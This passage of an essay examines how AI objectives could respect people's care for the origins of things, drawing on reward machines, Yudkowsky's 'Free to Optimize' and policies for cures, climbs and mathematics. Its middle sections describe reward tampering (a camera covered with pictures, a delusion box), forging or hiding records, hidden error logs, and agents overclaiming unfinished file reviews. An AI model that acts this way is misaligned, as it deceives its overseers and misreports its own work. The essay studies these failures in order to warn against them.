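*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that these restrictions apply to rewards that are Markov with respect to the same state space as the environment, so they depend on what the designers have left out of the state. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, summarise that paper's main theorem, that a Markov reward can represent a preference if and only if the preference satisfies the four standard axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth about time.

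An AI that learns what people want may represent it in the wrong form. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective and points out that many methods for learning rewards assume the desired objective is Markovian. An AI using such a method could observe the grandmother's family for years and never correctly represent their view of mixed quilts.

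### Giving the AI a memory

The standard fix is to add a record of the past to the state. In the quilt example, the state only needs to include who made the top. The reward for the backing can then depend on that, which removes the contradiction.

In *Reward Machines* (2020), Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues developed a general way of doing this, which they had first proposed in 2018. A reward machine is a small set of memory states, with rules for moving between them when certain events happen. In their example, an agent has to fetch coffee and deliver it to an office. The machine starts in one memory state and moves to a second when the agent picks up the coffee. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the office if the machine is in the second state, but nothing for reaching the same spot if it is still in the first.

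S is the set of environment states, and U is now the set of memory states. The reward depends on history when defined over S alone, but it is an ordinary Markov reward over the pairs in S × U, so standard learning methods work again. The forest example needs only two memory states, "never cleared" and "cleared". The machine moves from the first to the second when anyone clears the trees and never moves back. The two routes now end in different pairs, (W, never cleared) and (W, cleared), which the designers can score 10 and 6.

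In *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, Haskell (2026) works out the smallest memory that a given preference needs. Roughly, two histories can share a memory state if they led to the same physical state, the person is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and this remains true after any further step. A preference that depends only on whether a forest has ever been cleared needs two memory states, but one that depends on how long ago it was cleared needs many more.

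Later work has made reward machines more practical. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends them to rewards that vary at random, and *RM-VLM* (2026) starts from task descriptions in ordinary language. But every reward machine relies on a labelling function, which determines when an event such as "clearing" has happened. Someone still has to decide whether felling a tenth of the trees or pulling up invasive weeds counts as clearing, and Elliot and his critics disagree over the same kind of question.

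### When the record is false

The memory is part of the world, so an AI may be able to change it. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the danger with a simulated agent that earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area. The agent sees only four squares at a time. By visiting a certain spot, it can, in effect, tape a picture of a diamond to its camera lens. The most rewarding plan is to cover the whole view with pictures and then walk to the goal area.

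*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) presents a more general argument by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau about a "delusion box", which lets an agent alter its own observations. The agent always gets the maximum reward of 1 with the box, and gets an average reward of r, less than 1, without it. If p is the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, choosing the box is worth at least p, and not choosing it is worth at most rp + (1 − p). When r is 0.8, choosing the box is certain to be better once p exceeds five sixths, and the agent can raise p by exploring.

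Basing a machine's objective on people's beliefs is no safer than basing it on a written record. The table below compares three objectives, using invented numbers. A forest that nobody has cleared is worth 10, a rebuilt one is worth 6, and the timber is worth 3. People assume a forest is untouched unless they read otherwise, and they trust whatever record they read.

| What the AI does | Score by the record | Score by people's beliefs | Score by what happened |
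|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the forest alone | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Clears and rebuilds it, and publishes the fact | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Clears and rebuilds it, and files the fact where nobody looks | 9 | 13 | 9 |
| Clears and rebuilds it, and forges the record | 13 | 13 | 9 |

If the objective depends on the record of the forest's history, the AI does best by forging that record. If it depends on people's beliefs about the history, hiding an accurate record works just as well. Leaving the forest alone is the best plan only if the objective depends on the history itself. The watermarks and signed files that identify AI-made work are also records, so an AI whose objective depends on records would have the same reason to strip or forge them.

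Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, mathematically studied the second objective in training where people see only part of what an AI does and reward it for what they think it did. In their example, an AI assistant installs some software and hides the error messages. The person checking its work sees a clean log and prefers it to an accurate one that shows an error. Under certain assumptions, they proved that if an AI performs worse than it could have because it maximises this kind of approval, it must be doing at least one of two things. Either it makes its results look better than they are (deceptive inflation), or it sacrifices real performance to make a good impression (overjustification).

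Secretly clearing the forest is deceptive inflation. Overjustification would be less obvious. An AI might leave the forest standing but make the valley less wild by filling it with cameras and signs to assure visitors that it was wild.

There is some evidence that training on approval has such effects. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that this training raised human approval by 9.4 per cent on one question-answering task and 14.3 per cent in programming, but barely made the answers more correct.

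AI agents' accounts of their own work are also unreliable records at present. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files short enough to read in full. In 67.9 per cent of runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80.4 per cent of those runs, the agent either claimed a complete review in its final report or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. Nobody had told the agents to lie or pressured them. In a related study of coding agents, *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69.3 per cent of the unfaithful claims overstated what the agent had achieved.

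These studies don't show that the agents falsified anything to earn reward, and Smyth and colleagues deliberately avoid judging intent. But a review of files is valuable largely because someone has read them, and the researchers could establish that only from logs of the agents' actions, not from the agents' reports.

### Aiming at what really happened

The third objective seems right, but designers can't give an AI direct access to the facts. The score has to be computed from information about them, and Everitt and colleagues discuss two possible sources of that information.

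One way to represent an outcome's history is with the full log of the AI's own actions and observations. In principle, a reward function could use the log to give a reward only if the AI had taken an acceptable route. But if the designers could specify the acceptable route in that much detail, they would hardly need the AI to find it.

Bill Hibbard proposed the other option, which is to base the reward on the AI's own beliefs about the world rather than on other people's beliefs. An AI that clears the forest and edits the register still believes that it cleared the forest, so the forgery doesn't increase its reward. It might instead try to corrupt its own beliefs. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent has no reason to do this if it plans as though its current model of the world will guide all its future choices, provided that the reward function stays fixed and the model affects the world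 only through the agent's actions.

Hibbard's proposal depends on the designers reading the AI's beliefs correctly. If they can't, the AI may do well by entering a state that they misinterpret. The proposal also depends on choosing the right objective, since some utility functions directly favour self-delusion, as *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out.

An AI with this objective would still be uncertain about events before its time. If it thought there was an 80 per cent chance that nobody had ever cleared a certain forest, it would value the forest at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2. That estimate could be wrong, but the AI couldn't raise it by forging a forester's diary.

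### The AI that gives you $250

People who want to do things themselves want the result to depend on them. This is partly a matter of counterfactual dependence, the degree to which the outcome would have differed if they had acted differently. Even a perfect account of what happened would leave that out.

Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* describes a very powerful AI whose goal is for you to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750 without help, so it gives you $250. A second AI gives you $1,000,000 whatever you do, and you also earn your $999,750. A third also gives you $1,000,000, but only because its goal is for you to end up with exactly $1,999,750. The table adds a fourth AI, which gives you $250 whatever you do.

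| The AI's policy | Your total with full effort | Your total with no effort | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make sure you have at least $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Give you $1,000,000 whatever you do | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |
| Make sure you have exactly $1,999,750 | $1,999,750 | $1,999,750 | $0 |
| Give you $250 whatever you do | $1,000,000 | $250 | $999,750 |

Yudkowsky presents the example as an argument between two views. On the first view, the AI that gave you $250 hardly interfered, because you made 99.975 per cent of the million yourself. On the second, your work made no difference to the total, because that AI would have given you the whole million if you had done nothing. Every dollar you earned after the other AI's flat gift, however, increased your total. So on the second view, the AI with the larger gift helped you more but "constrained your destiny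 less".

According to the first view, you would have only $250 if you stopped working now, because the AI has already given you the money and left. That would be right if the gift were fixed, as in the last row. But the AI chose $250 because it predicted that you would work. If you had been someone who wouldn't work, it would have predicted that and given you more.

The first policy works like a tax. For each dollar you earn, up to a million, the AI gives you a dollar less, which is a tax rate of 100 per cent, compared with zero for the flat gift. For people who can earn more than the million-dollar minimum, the amount they end up with still depends partly on their work. Someone capable of earning $1,500,000 would gain $500,000 by working.

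The third case raises the most serious objection. The second and third AIs act identically, each handing you $1,000,000, and you end up with the same amount. If you mind one and not the other, your preference seems to depend on the helper's reasoning and not only on its acts. On the first view, this is "a bit scary", and it is unclear how an AI could help somebody whose wishes depend on the exact algorithm it uses to decide.

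Someone who holds Yudkowsky's second view accepts this consequence. They wouldn't care who cured cancer, as long as somebody did, but they care about making money partly for the sake of making it. As Yudkowsky puts it, "My utility function is not up for grabs." On this view, an AI should respect people's wish not to be steered too closely, even if that wish depends on how the AI makes its decisions. Nor are the AI's algorithm and its act really separate, since an AI with a different aim would probably not have given you exactly $250.

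A reader's comment on the essay suggests a simpler reply. The preference can be about what the AI *would have done* if you had worked more or less hard, rather than about how it reasons. This seems right, because two AIs that reason differently but would give you the same amount at every level of effort leave you equally free. Defining the preference this way also makes it less worrying, because engineers could give a copy of the AI different predictions about you and see how much it gives you.

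Counterfactual dependence would still be a terrible thing to maximise, because an AI could increase it by confiscating the savings of anyone who stopped working. Whether an outcome depends on someone also varies with how one describes the outcome. If the grandmother stops quilting and the AI delivers a machine-made quilt, her grandson will still have a quilt. Whether he has a quilt doesn't depend on her, but whether he has a quilt she made depends on her completely, and no honest AI can supply that in her place. This partly protects people who value human origins from the AI in the first row.

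### Mixed authorship

Most real work will be a mixture, and the obvious measures of a person's part in it give conflicting results. Your share of the final total is 99.975 per cent under the first policy and just under 50 per cent with the flat gift of $1,000,000, but the total's counterfactual dependence on you is greater with the flat gift.

A rule such as "at least half the stitches by hand" needs a running count. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that reward machines can't count how many times something has happened, though they can count up to a fixed limit if they have enough memory states, and other kinds of program can count further. Deciding what to count is a much harder problem. Measured by lines of text, Alpöge's share of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude is presumably tiny. But if Claude would not have found the proof without his idea, all of it depended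 on him. All of it also depended on Claude, so their shares add up to 200 per cent. Under the same test, neither of two contributors gets any share if either would have succeeded alone, as with the lifeguard whose colleague was on duty.

Splitting the credit evenly between indispensable partners would avoid these totals, but it would treat someone who typed one lucky sentence like someone who spent a month directing the AI. Nobody can rerun that month without the person to see what the AI would have done. The best an AI can do may be to record separately who had the idea, who chose among the drafts and who did the sewing. The grandson could then decide which of these facts he cares about. If the AI has to choose between two half-handmade quilts for him, it will still need a way to weigh designing a quilt against spending a winter sewing one.

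## Policies an AI could follow, and what each costs

An AI could know who designed and sewed a quilt without knowing whether to offer the grandmother a machine. Its designers could give it any of six policies. It could ignore origins and make people as happy as possible, supply convincing imitations, or satisfy people's informed preferences about origins. It could also set stable background rules and otherwise leave people to act, help only when asked and say plainly what it did, or delay irreversible replacements so that people can decide later.

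### Ignoring origins, or imitating them

Caring about origins always burdens somebody, which is the best reason to ignore them. If a winter of sewing makes nobody happier, the grandmother has hurt her hands for nothing. The hedonist Jeremy Bentham held that push-pin, a children's game, is as valuable as poetry if it gives as much pleasure, and he would presumably have said the same of a machine's quilt. But ignoring origins could also permit the forged note. An uncle might decide against forging it because the grandson could find out, but a very capable AI could make sure that he never did.

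An AI that supplied imitations would treat the wish for an original as a wish for something that seems original. Krieger came close to defending this policy when he guessed that very little was wrong with plastic trees. It works best when nobody can have the original. If a grandmother has died and her quilt has burned, a labelled duplicate may be the kindest thing anyone can offer. The policy is weakest when the original is still available, because people who care about its history will refuse an imitation if they know what it is. The AI could then satisfy them only by hiding that the object is an imitation, which gives it the strongest reason to deceive the people who would mind most.

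### Satisfying informed preferences

An AI could instead work out what each person would want if well informed, and provide that. It would bring the grandson his grandmother's quilt, and a machine-made one to a neighbour who only wants to be warm. It would not have to decide whether origins really matter. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is the best-known version.

The main problem is that the AI would influence the preferences it was trying to satisfy. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people who have made a choice tend to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, mostly when their first preference was weak or uncertain. If an AI offered the grandson a machine's quilt in November and he accepted it without a strong preference, he might sincerely prefer it by spring. The AI would then conclude that it had guessed correctly. Asking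 him doesn't avoid the problem, because the preferences people express also depend on whether they have to choose between things, rate them or price them.

Kanwal and Tran want designers to govern this influence so that people's values change only in ways that are coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and acceptable to them on reflection. That would rule out an AI that gave people a craving for machine-made quilts, but it might still allow the November offer, since the grandson could know all the facts and be glad his tastes had changed.

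*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains why more information can't always settle such cases. If someone's preferences change because she has learned something, an AI has more reason to follow the later ones. But people also change their values deliberately, for example by practising an art so that they can appreciate it. Someone who takes up quilting may come to care a great deal about hand stitching. She wasn't misinformed before, so an AI that looks for her informed preferences still has to choose between the earlier and later ones.

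### Better rules and no meddling

Yudkowsky himself prefers an AI that doesn't manage individual lives at all. In *Free to Optimize*, he starts from the legal principle that courts should follow precedent so that the law is predictable enough for people to plan around. A powerful AI could do something similar by giving people a world with better rules, as long as the rules were stable and simple enough to understand. People will pray to anything that resembles a god, he says, but they deal with gravity by learning how it works and designing aeroplanes accordingly.

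He has two kinds of harmful help in mind. An AI can weaken the connection between what people do and what happens to them, for example by topping up everyone's earnings to a million dollars. Its help can also be so reliable that people stop trying, as some heirs to large trust funds do. A stable rule avoids the first harm because it doesn't adjust to each person's efforts, but it may not avoid the second, since a law of nature under which nobody could go hungry would be at least as reliable as a trust fund.

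One of his readers objected that the rules people want may be too complicated to work like gravity. Under a rule that nobody dies in an accident unless they knowingly accepted the risk, for example, something would have to work out what each climber knew and accepted, so people would in effect be living under a mind. Someone replied that people can predict judges, whose reasoning is also complicated, because they can reason in a similar way, but admitted that this works less well for a mind much smarter than ours. Another reader complained that the AI would still determine everything, since it would have set the rules. This worries some people more than it should, because the inventors of chess determined how the pieces move without determining who wins.

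A more practical drawback is that stable rules are inflexible. If the AI makes an exception whenever a rule serves somebody badly, it is meddling again, and if it never does, that person has to live with the result. Stable rules also don't protect a wild valley unless one of them covers such places.

### An assistant that waits to be asked

Tan and colleagues propose that an AI should follow standards suited to its social role instead of trying to maximise preference satisfaction. People already apply such standards without needing a theory of welfare. A good mathematics tutor holds back the answer, and a good mountain guide helps clients reach the top without carrying them. But it would be disgraceful for a doctor to hold back a treatment so that a colleague could get the credit for discovering it.

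Tan and colleagues suggest that a general-purpose AI should aim to be a good assistant. It doesn't assume it knows what people want. When someone has to choose between things that are hard to compare, it explains the options without pretending to know which is best. It leaves room for people's values to change but doesn't manipulate them, and it may refuse to harm others. An AI that helped only when asked and said plainly what it had done would fit most of this description. The grandmother could ask it to cut the cloth and leave the sewing to her, and the grandson could find out what she had asked for.

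Mathematicians have begun to write plain disclosure into their standards. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, asks them to disclose the automated tools they use. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) comments that the field should above all avoid a situation where authors use AI secretly because they fear their colleagues' criticism.

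A policy of waiting for a request fails when the help affects people other than the one who asked. Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), says that people are now mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". A mere rumour that somebody is working on a problem can set off a huge AI effort to solve it first, and he fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising ideas. This can happen even if everyone in the race asked for the help they got and every AI honestly reported what it did. Some of the people affected can't ask at all, such as unconscious patients or people not yet born.

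### Delaying what nobody can undo

The best-known case for keeping options open is the philosopher William MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025). He wants to delay events that could commit civilisation to one path, and his main examples are dictatorship and the division of resources in space. He proposes that major new laws and institutions expire after a fixed time, perhaps 20 years, unless people renew them, an approach that would also work for forests. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite network, began with interim agreements, and MacAskill says this helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

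A ban on replacing old forests could lapse in the same way, leaving the next generation to decide whether to renew it, but clearing the forests can't be undone. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the objection that people needn't prepare now for most of the problems advanced AI will bring, because a superintelligence that shared their aims could solve them later. Perhaps it could also help people decide whether origins matter, but its advice would come too late for any forest already cleared.

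How long an AI should wait depends on how much is lost by waiting. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 0.2 chance that an old forest has irreplaceable value, and that this value is 100. The expected loss from replacing it now is 0.2 × 100 = 20. If waiting until people know more would cause a loss of 5, the AI should wait. If waiting would cause a loss of 30, perhaps because people urgently need the land, it should replace the forest. The AI doesn't need a precise estimate of the chance, only to know whether it is above 0.05 in the first case or 0.3 in the second.

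The calculation assumes that people will learn the answer while they wait. If there is only an even chance that they will, and they will otherwise replace the forest anyway, waiting saves an expected 10 instead of 20. The losses from waiting can also add up, and at 5 a year, two years would cancel the expected saving of 10.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) finds a similar pattern in his model of how long to delay superintelligence while researchers make it safer. The longest delays make sense when safety research is progressing fairly slowly. If it is barely progressing, waiting gains so little that launching is usually better, although never launching is best in the model when the risk is extremely high. By the same reasoning, "let people decide later" is a weak argument for delay if nobody is doing anything to help them decide.

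Waiting a year leaves people free to replace a forest later, but a patient may die during the delay. That death is as irreversible as the loss of the forest, so when lives are at stake the AI has to count irreversible losses on both sides. If the delay in the illustration caused deaths, the waiting cost would have to include the lives lost at their full value, and it could easily exceed 20.

Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. No single cure would prevent all those deaths, and he considers only the interests of people who already exist. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, calls the case for rushing "abhorrent" in present circumstances because he fears that AI could kill him before he reaches 65. They disagree about how dangerous AI is, but neither argument is a reason to hold back a safe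 treatment so that a human can discover it.

### A cure, a mountain and a theorem

The six policies give quite different results for a disease, a mountain and an open mathematical problem whose solution would help doctors.

| Policy | Curing a disease | Climbing a mountain | Solving the open problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise happiness | Cure it now | Give the climber the thrill at home | Solve it now and cheer up the mathematicians |
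| Supply imitations | Cure it now and let researchers think they did it | Simulate the climb | Solve it now and plant hints for someone to "discover" |
| Satisfy informed preferences | Cure it now, as patients wish | Let her climb, if she would still want to | Weigh patients' wishes against mathematicians' |
| Set stable rules | Make protection part of the background, like clean water | Let her climb under rules she knows in advance | Follow a general rule, such as releasing whatever saves lives |
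| Help only when asked | Cure it when a patient or doctor asks | Give the help she asks for | Solve it when anybody asks |
| Delay replacements | Wait only if the researchers' chance of discovery counts as irreplaceable | Nothing to delay | Let people try first while patients wait |

Curing the disease is the easiest case, because only the delay policy might make patients wait so that researchers could find the cure themselves. An AI that supplied imitations would cure the disease at once but lie to the researchers.

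The mountain climb is nearly as easy a case, because nobody else is waiting for the climber to reach the top. A simulated climb doesn't give her what she wants. If the AI helps only when asked, she can ask for a weather forecast and refuse a lift to the top. If she falls into a crevasse and shouts for help, it should rescue her. If the AI follows stable rules, those rules determine whether it rescues her, but she would at least have known them before she set out.

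The case of an open problem is much harder. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes the reaction after OpenAI announced on 8 September that its models had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he didn't expect ever again to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it". If such a proof would also lead to better cancer drugs, patients would be worse off for every month the AI left the problem to human researchers.

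Mathematicians who agreed to a delay might see no harm from it, because the harm would fall on patients decades later. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) models a one-year pause in science. In the model, nobody's chances of survival change until the missing research would have reached patients. People born after that live their whole lives with medicine somewhat behind where it would have been.

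So the AI should release the proof if lives depend on it, but mathematicians could still have work to do. Tao describes finding a proof as the first of five stages. The others are checking it, explaining it clearly, getting others to absorb and accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. He thinks that many applications become feasible only after the last stage, and that AI tools are least able to speed up that stage. If he is right, the patients also need mathematicians for that work. If AI learns to do it too, leaving it to the AI will again be better for the patients.

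If the drug doesn't depend on anyone understanding the proof, the AI could release the drug, say that it has a proof, and show the proof only to people who ask. Mathematicians could then look for their own proof without seeing the AI's, at least until someone asked for it and posted it, which would take about a day.

Going fast could also destroy expertise that people need later. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who sees a chance that "human expertise in mathematics is totally lost". If that happened, nobody could judge for themselves whether an AI's mathematics was being put to sensible medical use. Tao would restrict AI tools quite tightly in the training of young mathematicians, since students can hand in correct homework without becoming mathematicians. Unlike holding back the proof, this protects expertise without making any patient wait.

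### Refusing help for yourself and for other people

In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) are enthusiastic about what AI can do for mathematics but also respect colleagues who choose not to use it, whom they call "AI-vegan mathematicians". The name fits because a vegan decides what she herself eats. The grandmother may refuse a sewing machine on the same grounds, and an adult patient may refuse a drug because an AI designed it, even if others think this foolish.

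Groups can also agree among themselves on what to refuse. Chess players, for example, ban engines from tournaments. Tao suggests that journals shouldn't publish a result unless its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, even if a computer has verified the proof. This seems acceptable as long as the proof is available elsewhere, because then the rule applies only to people who want to publish in those journals.

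Imposing a refusal on outsiders takes a much stronger reason. *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) reports that 25 Fields Medal winners declared a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and mathematics. Their declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). In the same piece, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that the objections "will not age well", because ideas of mathematical understanding have changed many times before. Fields medallist Tim Gowers explained on his blog why he hadn't signed.

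Mathematicians have a right to a say in what happens to their field, but 7,000 of them can't give up a treatment on behalf of the patients who need it. They also disagree about what they want to keep. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a workshop where some participants were glad to let computers do the tedious parts of proofs, while others thought those parts might be essential to the craft.

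The conflict is sharper when one side is poor. Suppose villagers beside a wild valley want a dam because they have no reliable electricity, while a million hikers in richer countries want the valley left alone. An AI that simply added up preferences might side with the hikers because there are more of them. Tan and colleagues argue that the people a decision affects most should sometimes get extra weight or even a veto, partly because they tend to know most about its effects. Here, that favours the villagers. This principle helps less if a second village regards the valley as its ancestral home, since both villages then have a good claim to a veto.

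If the hikers still want the valley to stay wild, they should pay the villagers at least what the dam would have brought, before the villagers give anything up. A capable AI may be able to lower that cost. If it can rebuild an ecosystem, it can probably find a way to supply the village with electricity without flooding the valley, and it should try that before asking anyone to make a sacrifice.

Customers who love crafts such as hand-woven cloth can pay more for them, but they can't ask an AI to keep machines away from weavers who are tired of being poor. If weavers want to go on working by hand and cheap cloth ruins them, society owes them a living, but not a ban on cheap cloth that would leave their neighbours without affordable blankets.

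### Who should decide

AI companies shouldn't settle these questions alone. Tan and colleagues warn that trying to build one AI that serves everyone's combined preferences would probably end in a "tyranny of creator values". They prefer many AI systems, each following standards that the people it affects have negotiated. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* recommends that mathematicians' own diverse values, rather than AI developers' commercial interests, guide how they adopt the technology.

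Yudkowsky accepts a version of this restriction on himself. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he says his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf. He would like a superintelligence to set better rules and then fade into the background, "silent as the laws of Nature once were". But he says he is "barred" from programming this wish into an AI, because its values should come from all of humanity, not its programmers.

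The economist Robin Hanson objected that a preference for whatever a certain process produces is still one's own preference, and that many people would regard trying to impose it on them as an act of war. Yudkowsky answered that dividing a pie fairly isn't morally equivalent to seizing all of it. Hanson is right that somebody has to choose the process, but the same is true of a market or a parliament, which is a reason to choose the process openly and let people change it later.

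People should decide about their own quilts and climbs, and those who share a valley or a profession should decide about it together, giving extra weight to whoever would bear the burden. People can appoint someone to speak for a valley that nobody visits. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person with two guardians, and the government nominates one and the river's Māori tribes nominate the other. An AI could tell such guardians what a project would destroy and what people would lose if it were delayed, and leave the decision to them.

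An AI shouldn't decide according to its own taste, even if that taste favours human work. The bias towards human labels that Haverals and Martin found in language models is probably an accident of training, and the next model might have the opposite bias. An AI in wide use would also apply its taste to everyone, including people who prefer machine-made quilts. If it preferred handmade quilts strongly enough, it would have a reason to keep people sewing them whether they wanted to or not.
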